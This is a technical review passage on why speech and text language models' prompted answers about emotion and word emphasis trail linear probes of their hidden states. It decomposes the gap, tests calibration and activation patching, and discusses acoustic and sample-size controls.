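- **Fitted rule** ($A_{\rm aff}$): how often a linear classifier finds the right emotion from the option scores alone.
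- **Probe** ($A_{\rm state}$): how often a linear classifier finds it from the whole hidden state.

The fitted rule and the probe both learn from labelled clips, and the researchers test them on speakers absent from the training data. The probe reads the final hidden state, which the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix to get its scores. The fitted rule reads those scores, so its input differs from the probe's only by that multiplication. In many of the other comparisons, the probe reads the encoder, and the model produces its answer dozens of layers later.

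Adding and subtracting the two middle accuracies splits the probe-prompt gap into three parts:

$$A_{\rm state}-A_{\rm gen}=(A_{\rm opt}-A_{\rm gen})+(A_{\rm aff}-A_{\rm opt})+(A_{\rm state}-A_{\rm aff}).$$

The first part, the endpoint gap, is what the model loses if it doesn't write the option with the highest score. The *decision-rule gap* is what it loses by choosing the highest score when a better rule could use the same scores. The last part, the *readout-coverage gap*, is the accuracy available from the hidden state but not from the option scores. For Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, the four accuracies are 0.5265, 0.5265, 0.7332 and 0.8714, so

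$$0.3449 = 0 + 0.2067 + 0.1382 .$$

About 60 per cent of the gap therefore arises after the model has computed its option scores.

The last two parts were positive for every model on both collections, but this was almost certain in advance. The fitted rule could reproduce the model's own rule, and the probe could reproduce the fitted rule because the option scores are a linear function of the hidden state. With enough training clips, neither part could fall much below zero, so the informative result is how large they are.

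### Where each model loses accuracy

The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points. It leaves out the highest option score, which matched the emitted answer to within 0.01 points in every case. The last column shows the gain from correcting for option bias.

| Recordings | Model | Answer | Fitted rule | Probe | Decision-rule gap | Coverage gap | Gain from correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
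| CREMA-D | Audio Flamingo 3 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| CREMA-D | Qwen2-Audio | 70.3 | 90.0 | 95.9 | 19.7 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| CREMA-D | Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 20.7 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
| CREMA-D | Kimi-Audio | 39.9 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 13.0 |
| CREMA-D | Phi-4 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 72.2 | 7.5 | 36.8 | 4.0 |
| VESUS | Audio Flamingo 3 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
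| VESUS | Kimi-Audio | 37.0 | 41.0 | 66.8 | 4.0 | 25.8 | 1.9 |
| VESUS | Qwen2-Audio | 36.8 | 43.6 | 60.3 | 6.8 | 16.7 | 5.9 |
| VESUS | Qwen2.5-Omni | 35.9 | 43.0 | 62.9 | 7.1 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| VESUS | Phi-4 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 56.6 | 2.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean | | 47.4 | 57.1 | 75.2 | 9.7 | 18.1 | 6.2 |

The endpoint gap is effectively zero, and every reply contained a valid letter, so this comparison avoids the refusals and disputes over wording that complicate many others. The researchers had to check which tokens each model uses. Audio Flamingo 3 puts a letter and a parenthesis in a single token, so scoring the bare letters would have measured tokens the model never outputs.

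On CREMA-D, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4 lose information about emotion at different stages. Qwen2-Audio's option scores are enough to identify the emotion in 90 per cent of clips, but choosing the highest-scoring option loses much of that information. For Phi-4, the probe identifies the emotion in 72.2 per cent of clips from the hidden state, while the fitted rule identifies it in only 35.4 per cent from the option scores. Better use of Phi-4's scores therefore could not recover most of the lost information.

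These patterns depend on the dataset as well as the model. On VESUS, Qwen2-Audio loses more before the scores than after them. The VESUS figures are less certain, though, because the dataset has only ten speakers. For Audio Flamingo 3, the 95 per cent interval for the coverage gap runs from 1.2 to 10.4 points, which is too wide to show which of its two gaps is larger.

On average, the coverage gap accounts for about two thirds of the total, but the probe's larger number of inputs could inflate this gap. In Qwen2.5-Omni the probe has 3,584 inputs, whereas the fitted rule has three, because only the differences between the four scores affect the choice. Two checks made little difference, though neither removes this imbalance. A small neural network with the same three inputs improved on the fitted rule by at most 2.7 points, and choosing the penalty on large weights in the same way for the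 probe and the fitted rule changed the coverage gap by at most 1.6 points.

The decision-rule gap can also overstate the model's fault. Suppose happy clips regularly got a very high score for "angry" and a fairly high one for "happy". The fitted rule could learn to classify that pattern as happy, although the model's own ranking is wrong. Making that correction requires labelled clips.

### Correcting for a favourite option

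One common reason for a poor decision rule is a preference for a particular option whatever the recording. Researchers can estimate such a preference without knowing the right answers. They run the model on a batch of clips, average the probability $\bar p_k$ that it gives each option, and add an offset to each score:

$$b_k=-\log \bar p_k+\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log \bar p_j .$$

Suppose the averages are 0.1 for happy, 0.2 for sad, 0.2 for angry and 0.5 for neutral. The offsets are then about +0.75, +0.06, +0.06 and −0.86. A clip with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 2 counts as neutral before the correction. Afterward its scores are 1.75, 0.06, 0.06 and 1.14, so it counts as happy. If its original neutral score were 4 instead of 2, it would stay neutral.

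*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, mainly for text. Across 13 tasks, it raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 66.2 to 74.4 per cent. An older approach estimates the bias by giving the model an empty input, such as "N/A". On one task that pairs questions with sentences, this older approach lowered accuracy from 81.2 to 56.9 per cent because the model did not treat "N/A" as empty. The equivalent for speech would be a silent recording, which a model might reasonably label neutral.

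For the speech models, Peng and Nuchged estimated separate offsets for each version of the question and applied them while the model generated its answer. Accuracy rose in all ten conditions, by between 1.0 and 13.9 points. The correction recovered between 27 and 87 per cent of the decision-rule gap, but on average only 22 per cent of the whole gap between answer and probe. The three conditions with the largest decision-rule gaps also had the three largest gains. Some gains required changing many answers. In Qwen2-Audio on VESUS, the correction altered 36 per cent of the answers for a gain of 5.9 points, which means that many of the new answers must also have been wrong.

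The correction needs a batch of unlabelled clips from the same kind of material. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten examples were enough for text, but the speech study used its whole test collections.

The correction's suitability also depends on the mix of clips, because it pushes the average preferences towards equality. This suits CREMA-D and VESUS, where the four emotions are about equally common. In a batch where 80 per cent of the clips were neutral, a model whose average preferences matched that mix exactly would get an offset of −1.9 for neutral and +0.6 for each other emotion, which would move its preferences away from the correct mix. Within those limits, recalibration is an easy check on any forced-choice result. It could also be tried on emphasis, where *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) found that a text model's prompted answers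 were less accurate than a probe.

### Directions the options do not register

No such correction can close the coverage gap, because the missing information is not in the option scores. The score for option $k$ is $z_k=w_k\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_k$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for that letter. If the state changes by $\delta$, the difference between two scores changes by

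$$(w_j-w_k)\cdot\delta .$$

Four options give three independent differences, or contrasts. A change to the hidden state that is perpendicular to all three leaves the choice among the letters unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Omni, such changes span 3,581 of the 3,584 dimensions.

A simpler case has two options, happy and sad, and a hidden state of three numbers, $(x, y, u)$, where $x$ is the score for happy and $y$ the score for sad. If $x$ and $y$ are equal for every clip, and $u$ is 1 for happy clips and −1 for sad ones, the options always tie, but a probe that reads $u$ is always right.

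The lettered answers may make this problem worse. In one version of the question, A and B stand for happy and sad, and in another they stand for sad and angry. If a hidden state represents anger in the same direction every time, that direction cannot match the letters in all four versions. The model has to convert the emotion into a letter before it answers, and part of the coverage gap may come from failures at that step. Asking for one-word answers would help show how much of the gap does.

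To look for emotion outside the readout, the researchers went back to $L^*$, the layer where the logit lens works best, one to four layers below the top. They removed everything in the directions of the four option tokens, trained a probe on the remainder using half the speakers, and kept the three directions the probe relied on most, which they call *readout-external*. They then used the other half of the speakers to measure how well new probes could recover emotion from these three directions alone.

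The table compares these results, in per cent, with those from the model's own three contrasts and from three random directions outside the readout. The last column gives the results of the same test after removing 20 acoustic measurements.

| Recordings | Model | Option contrasts | Random directions | Selected directions | Selected, acoustics removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Audio Flamingo 3 | 93.7 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 75.2 |
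| CREMA-D | Qwen2-Audio | 89.0 | 61.8 | 94.9 | 75.2 |
| CREMA-D | Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.2 | 52.8 | 85.8 | 56.2 |
| CREMA-D | Kimi-Audio | 60.2 | 46.7 | 82.3 | 49.4 |
| CREMA-D | Phi-4 | 34.2 | 32.0 | 66.8 | 34.7 |
| VESUS | Audio Flamingo 3 | 67.0 | 56.1 | 69.0 | 56.8 |
| VESUS | Kimi-Audio | 40.8 | 37.2 | 56.3 | 42.4 |
| VESUS | Qwen2-Audio | 46.3 | 35.9 | 60.6 | 46.3 |
| VESUS | Qwen2.5-Omni | 46.4 | 35.1 | 56.1 | 41.0 |
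| VESUS | Phi-4 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 48.1 | 34.9 |

This largely answers the objection about the number of inputs, since each probe here has three. The selected directions still have an advantage, because the researchers used emotion labels to pick them from thousands of possibilities, whereas the model's weights fix the option contrasts. In Phi-4, the contrasts are about as informative as random directions.

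### Is it emotion or loudness?

The selected directions might carry simple acoustic properties that differ between the emotions. In CREMA-D, angry clips are on average 13.7 decibels louder than sad ones, and loudness alone separates the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.98). A classifier given only ten measurements of duration, voicing, pitch and loudness identified the emotion in 64.0 per cent of CREMA-D clips, but in just 34.3 per cent of VESUS clips.

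Setting every clip to the same overall loudness changed the accuracy of the selected directions by at most 2.2 points. Differences in recording level, such as those from moving a microphone, therefore explain little of the result. But the test doesn't rule out an effect from changes in loudness within a clip. Some audio front ends may also even out the volume themselves, in which case the test would have barely changed the model's input.

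As a stricter control, the researchers used decision trees to predict each state's position along the selected directions from 20 acoustic measurements, then subtracted the predictions and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance everywhere. Phi-4's accuracy on CREMA-D fell from 66.8 to 34.7 per cent, and even before the subtraction it was hardly better than that of the classifier with ten measurements. On that dataset, Phi-4's hidden state may contain mostly raw evidence for an emotion and little judgement about it. The control is harsh, however, because it also removes genuine vocal cues to emotion. The results on VESUS are more convincing because simple measurements predict emotion so poorly there.

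### Replacing one part of the state

To find out whether the readout-external directions affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged transplanted only part of a state, a method that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes as a generalisation of ordinary activation patching. For a receiving clip $r$ and a donor clip $d$, the edit is

$$h_r\leftarrow h_r+P(h_d-h_r),$$

where $P$ keeps only the components in the chosen directions. The donor was the same speaker saying the same sentence with a different emotion. The researchers used four directions at a time: those of the option tokens, the four readout-external directions that best separated the emotions, or four random ones. They also replaced the whole state. The table shows how often the answer changed on CREMA-D, in per cent.

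| Model | Option-token directions | Selected external directions | Random external directions | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 11.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35.5 |
| Phi-4 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 27.4 |

In either collection, the selected external directions changed at most 2.1 per cent of answers, about two percentage points more than the random directions did. They made the answer match the donor's emotion significantly more often only in Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, by 1.1 points. Edit size cannot explain the weak effect in that case, because the external edit was more than twice as large as the edit to the option-token directions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the external edit was smaller than the option-token edit, so size may have contributed to the weak effect.

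The results for Audio Flamingo 3 suggest that it uses emotional information outside the four option-token directions. Replacing its whole hidden state changed 88.3 per cent of the answers, while replacing only those four directions changed 11.8 per cent. Unless parts of the state interact strongly, most of the effect must have come from other directions, which the last few layers then converted into option scores.

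Redundancy could explain why replacing those four directions had no effect. Three random directions in Audio Flamingo 3 are enough to recover the emotion in 86.9 per cent of clips, so the information must be spread widely across the state. After four directions are replaced, the original emotion is still available to later layers in the others. The researchers acknowledge that emotion may be distributed across more directions than they replaced. Replacing everything outside the option-token directions at once would better test whether the information there matters.

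By contrast, replacing Phi-4's whole state with the donor's changed 27.4 per cent of answers on CREMA-D, but raised the share that matched the donor's emotion by only 4.6 points there and 0.9 points on VESUS. Phi-4's lettered answers therefore seem to depend very little on emotion.

The effect of the replacements also depends on the layer. The researchers repeated them at eight depths in Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D. At layer 20 of 32, the selected external directions changed the answer 3.7 percentage points more often than random directions did, about twice the effect of the option-token directions at that layer. By layer 31, the external effect was 0.8 points and the option-token effect was 65.4. External information thus has more influence when there are still layers left to convert it. Even at layer 20, the replacements usually raised the score for the donor's emotion too little to change which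 option came first.

### Two verdicts on the same models

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged attributed Phi-4's failures on emotion to perception. The answer-position probe's results contradict this on both CREMA-D and VESUS. On VESUS, the probe is right for 56.6 per cent of clips.

The earlier stages of Phi-4 help explain the disagreement. On CREMA-D, probe accuracy peaked at 84 per cent inside the audio encoder, was 76 per cent in its last layer, and dropped to 54 per cent at the projector. The information must have passed through the projector in a form that the time-averaged probe there missed. On VESUS, no probe on an encoder layer exceeded 52 per cent accuracy, so the language model appears to make emotion easier for a linear probe to find.

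The finding of partial misinterpretation for Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS was based on a weak logit lens result. But the lens uses only fixed rows of the unembedding matrix, here those for words such as "happy" and "angry", so, like the option scores, it can miss information encoded in other directions. The probe, which can use any direction, classified 62.9 per cent of clips correctly. By this measure, most of the loss is a coverage gap.

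This does not settle whether the model interpreted the voice correctly, because a probe can learn to combine pitch, loudness and timing into a judgement that the model never made. After the strict acoustic control, the selected directions in Qwen2.5-Omni supported only 41.0 per cent accuracy on VESUS. The original verdict can therefore still be defended if interpretation means forming the category "angry", but not if the question is only whether the evidence reached the answer position.

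The interventions in the two studies also seem to conflict. Adding a class-mean direction moved the log-odds the intended way in all 18 combinations, while replacing the external directions rarely changed anything. For a small edit $\delta$, the change in the log-odds is roughly $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the state. The edit can be divided into three components:

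$$g\cdot\delta=g\cdot\delta_{\rm option}+g\cdot\delta_{\rm selected}+g\cdot\delta_{\rm rest}.$$

Steering changes all three terms, so it can have a strong effect even if the middle term is almost zero. Replacing external directions measures only the middle term. Replacing the whole state also changes all three terms, and it had large effects in most models in both studies.

The edits also differed in size and in what counted as success. In Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, the external replacement averaged only 2.3 per cent of the length of the hidden state, while steering at its basic strength was about 19 per cent. Any rise in the log-odds counted in favour of steering, whereas a replacement had to change which of four letters ranked first. The steering experiments also asked for one of two words instead of one of four letters.

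### Aligning the state with the answer

Closing a coverage gap requires changing how information reaches the option scores. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) tried this with text models in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. In the later layers, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, about as far apart as random directions. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest edit to the hidden state that makes the second probe's scores match those of the first.

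On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, KAPPA raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7 to 73.5 per cent, close to the 76.3 per cent of the probe for correct answers. Unlike the push towards "angry", KAPPA applies one procedure to every question without being told the answer. The directions it used were 65 to 70 degrees from those of the option tokens, which is further evidence that directions well away from the readout can influence an answer if enough layers follow.

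The improvement is weaker evidence that the model already encoded the correct answers, because KAPPA writes a trained probe's prediction into the hidden state. If the probe had learned quirks of TruthfulQA's wrong options, those would also raise the edited model's accuracy. Probes trained on one dataset often helped little on another. When Park and colleagues removed the options and let Qwen2.5 7B answer freely, accuracy rose only from 41.7 to 44.2 per cent.

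Phi-4 would be a good candidate for the same treatment because it has the largest coverage gap. Fitting the edit on CREMA-D and testing it on VESUS, with one-word answers as well as letters, would show whether the edit helped the model report emotion in general or only passed on what a probe had learned about one set of actors.

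## Which words are emphasised

Labels for emotion or speaking style describe a whole clip, but emphasis is labelled word by word, so a few hundred hours of speech provide millions of labelled examples. Researchers can also study emphasis in text models, because the wording of a sentence partly determines which words a reader will emphasise. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared probes with prompts in both speech and text models. The text experiments include controls that most speech studies lack.

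### Labels from pitch, loudness and length

The recordings come from LibriTTS, a collection of English audiobook readings. Software, not listeners, assigned the emphasis labels. In *Predicting Prosodic Prominence from Text with Pre-trained Contextualized Word Representations*, Talman, Suni and colleagues (2019) combined the pitch, energy and word durations of each sentence into a single curve. They then used a wavelet transform, which compares each part of the curve with its surroundings on several time scales, to score how much each word stands out. A word scoring below 0.4 counts as non-prominent, one between 0.4 and 1.2 as prominent, and one above 1.2 as very prominent.

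In one spoken reading of "Tell me you rascal, where is the pig?", "where" and "Tell" are very prominent, with scores of 2.160 and 1.473. "Pig" is prominent at 0.719, while "rascal" scores only 0.167, less than "me". Someone marking the emphasis from the text alone might well have chosen different words.

In the test set, 48.0 per cent of words are non-prominent, 27.3 per cent prominent and 24.7 per cent very prominent. The *word-majority baseline* gives each word whichever label it most often has in the training data, regardless of the sentence. It is right for 62.0 per cent of words.

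### Qwen2-Audio with and without the recording

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis probed Qwen2-Audio by averaging its hidden states over the frames of each word, and tested the probe on new speakers. At the best language-model layer, the third of 32, a linear probe identified the right prominence level for 74.4 per cent of words. They then gave the instruction-tuned version the recording and a numbered list of the words, and asked it to label each one. It labelled 39.2 per cent of words correctly, which is lower than both the 43.1 per cent it got from the text alone and the score it would have got by labelling every word non-prominent.

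This 35-point gap is weak evidence about how the model processes emphasis, because the model hardly did the task when prompted. When it could answer freely on 20 test sentences, it repeated the numbered words without labels for 14 of the sentences. It labelled 94 words in total and called 93 of them non-prominent. The probe also used the base version of the model, while the prompt used the instruction-tuned version, so further training may have changed the hidden states. Probing the instruction-tuned version would show whether it did.

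The probe's score of 74.4 per cent does not show that Qwen2-Audio has a concept of emphasis either. The labels are calculated from the recording, so a probe can succeed by recovering pitch, loudness and length. A classifier that used only word timings, such as durations and pauses, scored 65.0 per cent.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked that speech classifiers use the voice and not just the words. For 143 test sentences, they had a second recording of the same text by a different reader. A classifier on Whisper's encoder agreed with the labels for the recording it was given on 80.3 per cent of words, and with the labels for the other recording on 65.8 per cent. The text classifiers showed no such difference.

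A test with simpler labels gives a better idea of what Qwen2-Audio can report. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) used an actor's recordings of sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. The models received each recording with its transcript and had to name the stressed words. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio scored 33.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.5. It found 74.9 per cent of the stressed words, but only 35.9 per cent of the words it named were stressed.

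Yosha and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on about 17,000 synthetic clips. The model's F1 score rose to 85.9 with the audio encoder frozen, so the original encoder must have supplied enough information to find most of the stressed words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open whether fine-tuning can teach speech language models to report what their encoders contain, but it evidently can for deliberate stress in one actor's voice.

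### The same comparison in a text model

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis probed and prompted Qwen3.8 27B, the main text model. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, with the two higher levels merged in the last column.

| Method | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, best layer | 66.7 | 82.3 |
| Linear probe, embedding layer | 62.9 | 81.2 |
| Prompt, no examples | 58.6 | 78.8 |
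| Prompt, 500 examples | 62.0 | 78.3 |
| Word-majority baseline | 62.0 | 80.7 |

The embedding layer gives each word the same vector wherever it appears. A probe on this layer can learn that "the" is rarely emphasised, but it can't use the rest of the sentence. The 3.8-point difference between the two probes must therefore come from contextual information in the later layer. In speech, a probe on the encoder's first layer serves a similar purpose.

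The model's answers could have been less accurate than its knowledge allowed simply because the thresholds between levels were in the wrong places. To test this, the researchers used labelled sentences to fit a rule for choosing a level from the log-probabilities the model gave all three, much as Peng and Nuchged did with option scores for emotion. Accuracy rose only from 62.0 to 62.3 per cent.

Changing the question did not improve the results. On 500 development sentences, with 500 other sentences as examples, asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest gave 63.0 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for the original wording. The researchers also asked which of two words was more emphasised, for every pair in a sentence and in both orders, and converted each word's average probability of being chosen into an emphasis level. This gave 59.9 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent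 for the original question scored in the same way.

Both alternatives still rely on prompting the model for a judgement about language. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found that such judgements are a poorer guide to models' linguistic knowledge than the probabilities models assign to text. Writers use italics to mark emphasis, so a researcher could measure the probability the model assigns to italics on each word.

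### Telling one "where" from another

A method's accuracy depends both on knowing which words are usually emphasised and on using context to tell when a particular word is emphasised. To separate the two, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took 948 words that each occurred at least ten times in the test set and were emphasised in some sentences but not in others. For each word, they calculated an AUC, which measures how well a method's scores separate the emphasised occurrences from the rest, and then averaged the AUCs. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing. Because each word is compared only with itself, knowing how often a word like "where" is emphasised in general doesn't improve the result.

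The probe on the contextual layer scored 0.69 and the probe on the embedding layer 0.52. With 500 examples, the model's answers scored 0.63. The researchers calculated that this was about 63 per cent of the way from the embedding probe's score to the contextual probe's.

Without examples, the answers scored 0.53, or about 6 per cent of that distance based on the rounded figures. Adding 500 examples to the prompt raised accuracy only from 58.6 to 62.0 per cent, but it had a much greater effect on the gap in contextual information, which narrowed from almost total to about a third.

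Some of this contextual information is the word's position. When the researchers left out words at the end of a sentence or before punctuation, a classifier given only the position scored 0.58, while the model's answers scored 0.62.

### Two million labelled words against 500 sentences

The probe was trained on 116,263 labelled sentences, or about two million words, while the longest prompt contained 500 sentences. The probe may have done better only because it had more examples. When Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning with prompting in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, they used the same number of examples for both and found that the two generalised similarly.

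Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that a probe is a measuring instrument and need not be matched with the model as a learner. Training the probe does not change the model, whereas the model has to use the examples in a prompt. On this view, training the probe on only 500 sentences would make the measurement less precise without making the comparison fairer. The proper control is the same probe applied to the embedding layer.

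This is a good defence of the 3.8-point gap between the two probes, which had the same training data, but a weaker defence of the 4.7-point gap between the probe and the prompt. From labelled words, the probe learns facts about this collection, such as how often audiobook readers emphasise "where", that are hardly available to a model without examples. The word-majority baseline has the same advantage, so only matching it is a better result for the prompts than it sounds. The within-word test removes much of this advantage, and the probe still leads by 0.06.

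Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also point out that recalibrating the answers on 500 sentences instead of 50 made almost no difference. They take this as evidence that the gap does not come from unequal training data. But the recalibration uses only three numbers per word, so more labels soon stop improving it, while a probe with thousands of inputs can keep benefiting from them.

More training data can also change what a probe measures. Hewitt and Liang found that training part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences made them more selective, apparently because memorising random labels takes more examples than learning a real pattern. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore include the data a probe needs in its score. They train it on growing portions of the data and add up its surprise at each new portion:

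$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels, $t_i$ is the number of examples seen by step $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on them. The first $t_1$ labels take as many bits as blind guesses, and a low total means the probe learned quickly. On one layer of a text model, a probe scored 97.5 per cent on parts of speech and 91.9 per cent on random labels. The totals were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits.

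A learning curve of this kind for Qwen3.8 27B would show how much of the probe's lead depends on its two million words of training data. Existing evidence suggests that most of that data was unnecessary. A linear probe on BERT, a much smaller text model, scored 64.4 per cent when trained on 5,000 sentences and 64.6 per cent when trained on all 116,263. But 5,000 is still ten times as many as the prompt had. Small training sets can also be enough to produce a gap. On a different task, judging the quality of written answers, *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that probes trained on typically fewer than 100 examples per score clearly outperformed prompts to the same models.

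### What random word vectors can do

One of the study's controls gives more reason to doubt that the probe measures what a language model encodes. The researchers gave every word a random vector, containing no information from any language model, and trained a BiLSTM on these vectors. A BiLSTM is a network that reads a sentence in both directions, so it can combine each word with its neighbours. It scored 66.6 per cent, practically the same as the linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B. A BiLSTM scored 67.8 per cent on that model's contextual states and 66.5 per cent on its embedding layer.

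Labels, words and word order are therefore enough to reach the probe's accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a BiLSTM can learn much of the task on its own, and they base their claims about the hidden states on linear probes. A linear probe that reads one word's vector has no access to the neighbouring words, so any information about them in that vector must come from the model.

But the model might encode only the neighbouring words, and the probe might learn from the labels how those words predict emphasis. The embedding layer does not control for this because it contains no information about neighbouring words. The 2019 experiments suggest that this information helps a good deal in predicting emphasis. A support vector machine using fixed vectors for each word and the words on either side scored 65.4 per cent. A conditional random field, a much older kind of classifier, used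 nearby words, prefixes and suffixes and scored 66.4 per cent.

These classifiers gained most of the 3.8 points without a large language model. A linear probe on the embeddings of a word and its neighbours would be a better control. If it also reached about 66 per cent, the hidden states would contain the context needed to predict emphasis, but there would be little evidence that the model had computed emphasis from it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use "represented" to mean only that a trained linear classifier can recover the information.

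### Does the model answer a different question?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis offer three explanations for the gap. Numbered words and a fixed answer format may cause errors, three levels of emphasis may be hard to express in words, or the model's concept of emphasis may differ from the one used in the labels. They think the last is the most likely.

They doubt that the format matters much, because Qwen3.8 27B could choose only among valid labels, which rules out unreadable answers. The model may still have trouble using what it has computed to label a numbered list. The three-level scale is a poor explanation for the gap, because recalibration barely helps and the gap is almost as large, at 4.0 points, with two levels, where the model does not have to judge degrees of emphasis.

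The answers give some support to the idea that the models understand emphasis differently. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the highest level to the last word in 81.4 per cent of sentences, compared with 31.9 per cent in the labels. In English, the main accent of a phrase tends to fall on its last content word, so "pig" would be a sensible choice in the sentence about the rascal. But pitch and loudness often fall towards the end of a sentence, which can lower the last word's acoustic score. The instructions mentioned the tendency to accent the end of a phrase, but without that hint the commercial models still gave the highest level to between 54.4 and 73.2 per cent of last words.

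Models can do much better when the meaning determines which word is stressed. *Knowing What to Stress* (Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) pairs sentences with contexts that call for stress on a particular word. For example, if someone thought the essay ran in the spring, the reply should stress "winter". Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, chose the intended word 88.1 per cent of the time without examples. This figure may overstate its ability, because language models wrote the test and the researchers discarded items on which two other models disagreed. Still, people chose the intended word for between 80 and 94 per cent of a sample.

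Audiobook readers have more freedom. When two people read the same text, their labels matched for only 63.8 per cent of words. Suppose that a share $p_l$ of readers would give a word level $l$. Two readers then agree with probability $\sum_l p_l^2$, while the best possible guess is right with probability $\max_l p_l$, and

$$\sum_l p_l^2\le \max_l p_l\le \sqrt{\sum_l p_l^2}.$$

If 60, 30 and 10 per cent of readers would give a word each of three levels of emphasis, two readers agree 46 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most common level is right 60 per cent of the time. Over all words, the researchers estimate that the best possible accuracy from text is between 63.8 and 79.9 per cent. A model that described one plausible reading of each sentence might therefore score about 64 per cent, close to the prompted answers' 62.0 per cent. The probe can score higher because it learns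 to predict the most common reading, even if the model's reading is also reasonable.

The rewording experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because asking for the longest and loudest words should have brought the question closer to the labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis infer that telling the model which kind of emphasis they mean isn't enough. But their new question didn't fully describe what the labels measure, because it left out pitch. The labelling software's 2019 settings give pitch the same weight as duration and twice the weight of energy.

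Examples partly corrected the misunderstanding. With 500 of them, Qwen3.8 27B gave the highest level to 45.5 per cent of last words. Other work suggests why progress is slow. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) asked older models to label emotions in social media posts. Even with correct examples, the models' answers were closer to those they gave after randomly labelled examples than to the true labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reversed the meanings of the labels in the examples, and none of eight small and medium-sized models learned the reversed meanings. Larger models may be more flexible. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 examples raised the accuracy of Gemma-4 31B on one set of counting questions from 42.0 to 76.4 per cent.

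A different understanding of emphasis is a less convincing explanation for the speech models' poor results. Most models did badly on the recordings by Yosha and colleagues, even though the actor stressed particular words to convey a meaning, which is close to the everyday sense of emphasis.

Listeners' judgements would test the text model more directly. Morrison, Pawar and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourced and Automatic Speech Prominence Estimation*, paid people to mark the emphasised words in 3,626 LibriTTS clips. Scores from a similar wavelet method correlated at only 0.39 with these marks. Part of the mismatch is noise, since many clips had a single listener and listeners agreed only weakly with one another. The correlation was 0.53 on conversational recordings that 32 people had marked.

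Listeners also seem to apply a stricter standard than the software, which labels 52 per cent of words as prominent or very prominent. In *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (Wei, Aneja and colleagues, 2026), listeners marked between 15 and 22 per cent of words in acted speech as emphasised, although the instructions limited them to 30 per cent of the words in any one clip.

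Morrison and colleagues took their clips from a part of LibriTTS that also has the automatic labels. Researchers could therefore train the probe and score the prompted answers on both sets of labels for the same sentences. If the model's notion of emphasis is like a listener's, the gap between probe and prompted answers should be smaller on the listeners' marks than on the automatic labels.

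## What a gap between probe and prompt shows about what a model knows

While Talman and Chatzikyriakidis claim only that a classifier can recover emphasis, other researchers draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of result. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, argue that language models have numerical knowledge that they cannot reliably put into words. There are three main ways to interpret a gap of this kind:

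- **The elicitation view:** the model has the knowledge, and the question fails to bring it out.
- **The label view:** the probe learned the attribute from its labelled examples, and the model only passed on the evidence.
- **The use view:** the information is in the model, but it counts as knowledge only if the model can use it.

The elicitation view and the label view are conflicting accounts of what happens inside the model. The use view is partly a claim about what "knowledge" should mean, so it is compatible with either of the others.

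### Why decodability is cheap

The label view draws on a basic result in information theory. Let $X$ be a recording, $Y$ the speaker's tone and $H$ a hidden state that the network computes from the recording alone. Then

$$I(Y;H)\le I(Y;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. This is the *data-processing inequality*. It means that no layer can hold more information about the tone than the recording does. The two sides are equal if the network gives every recording a different hidden state, because someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the state to the sound.

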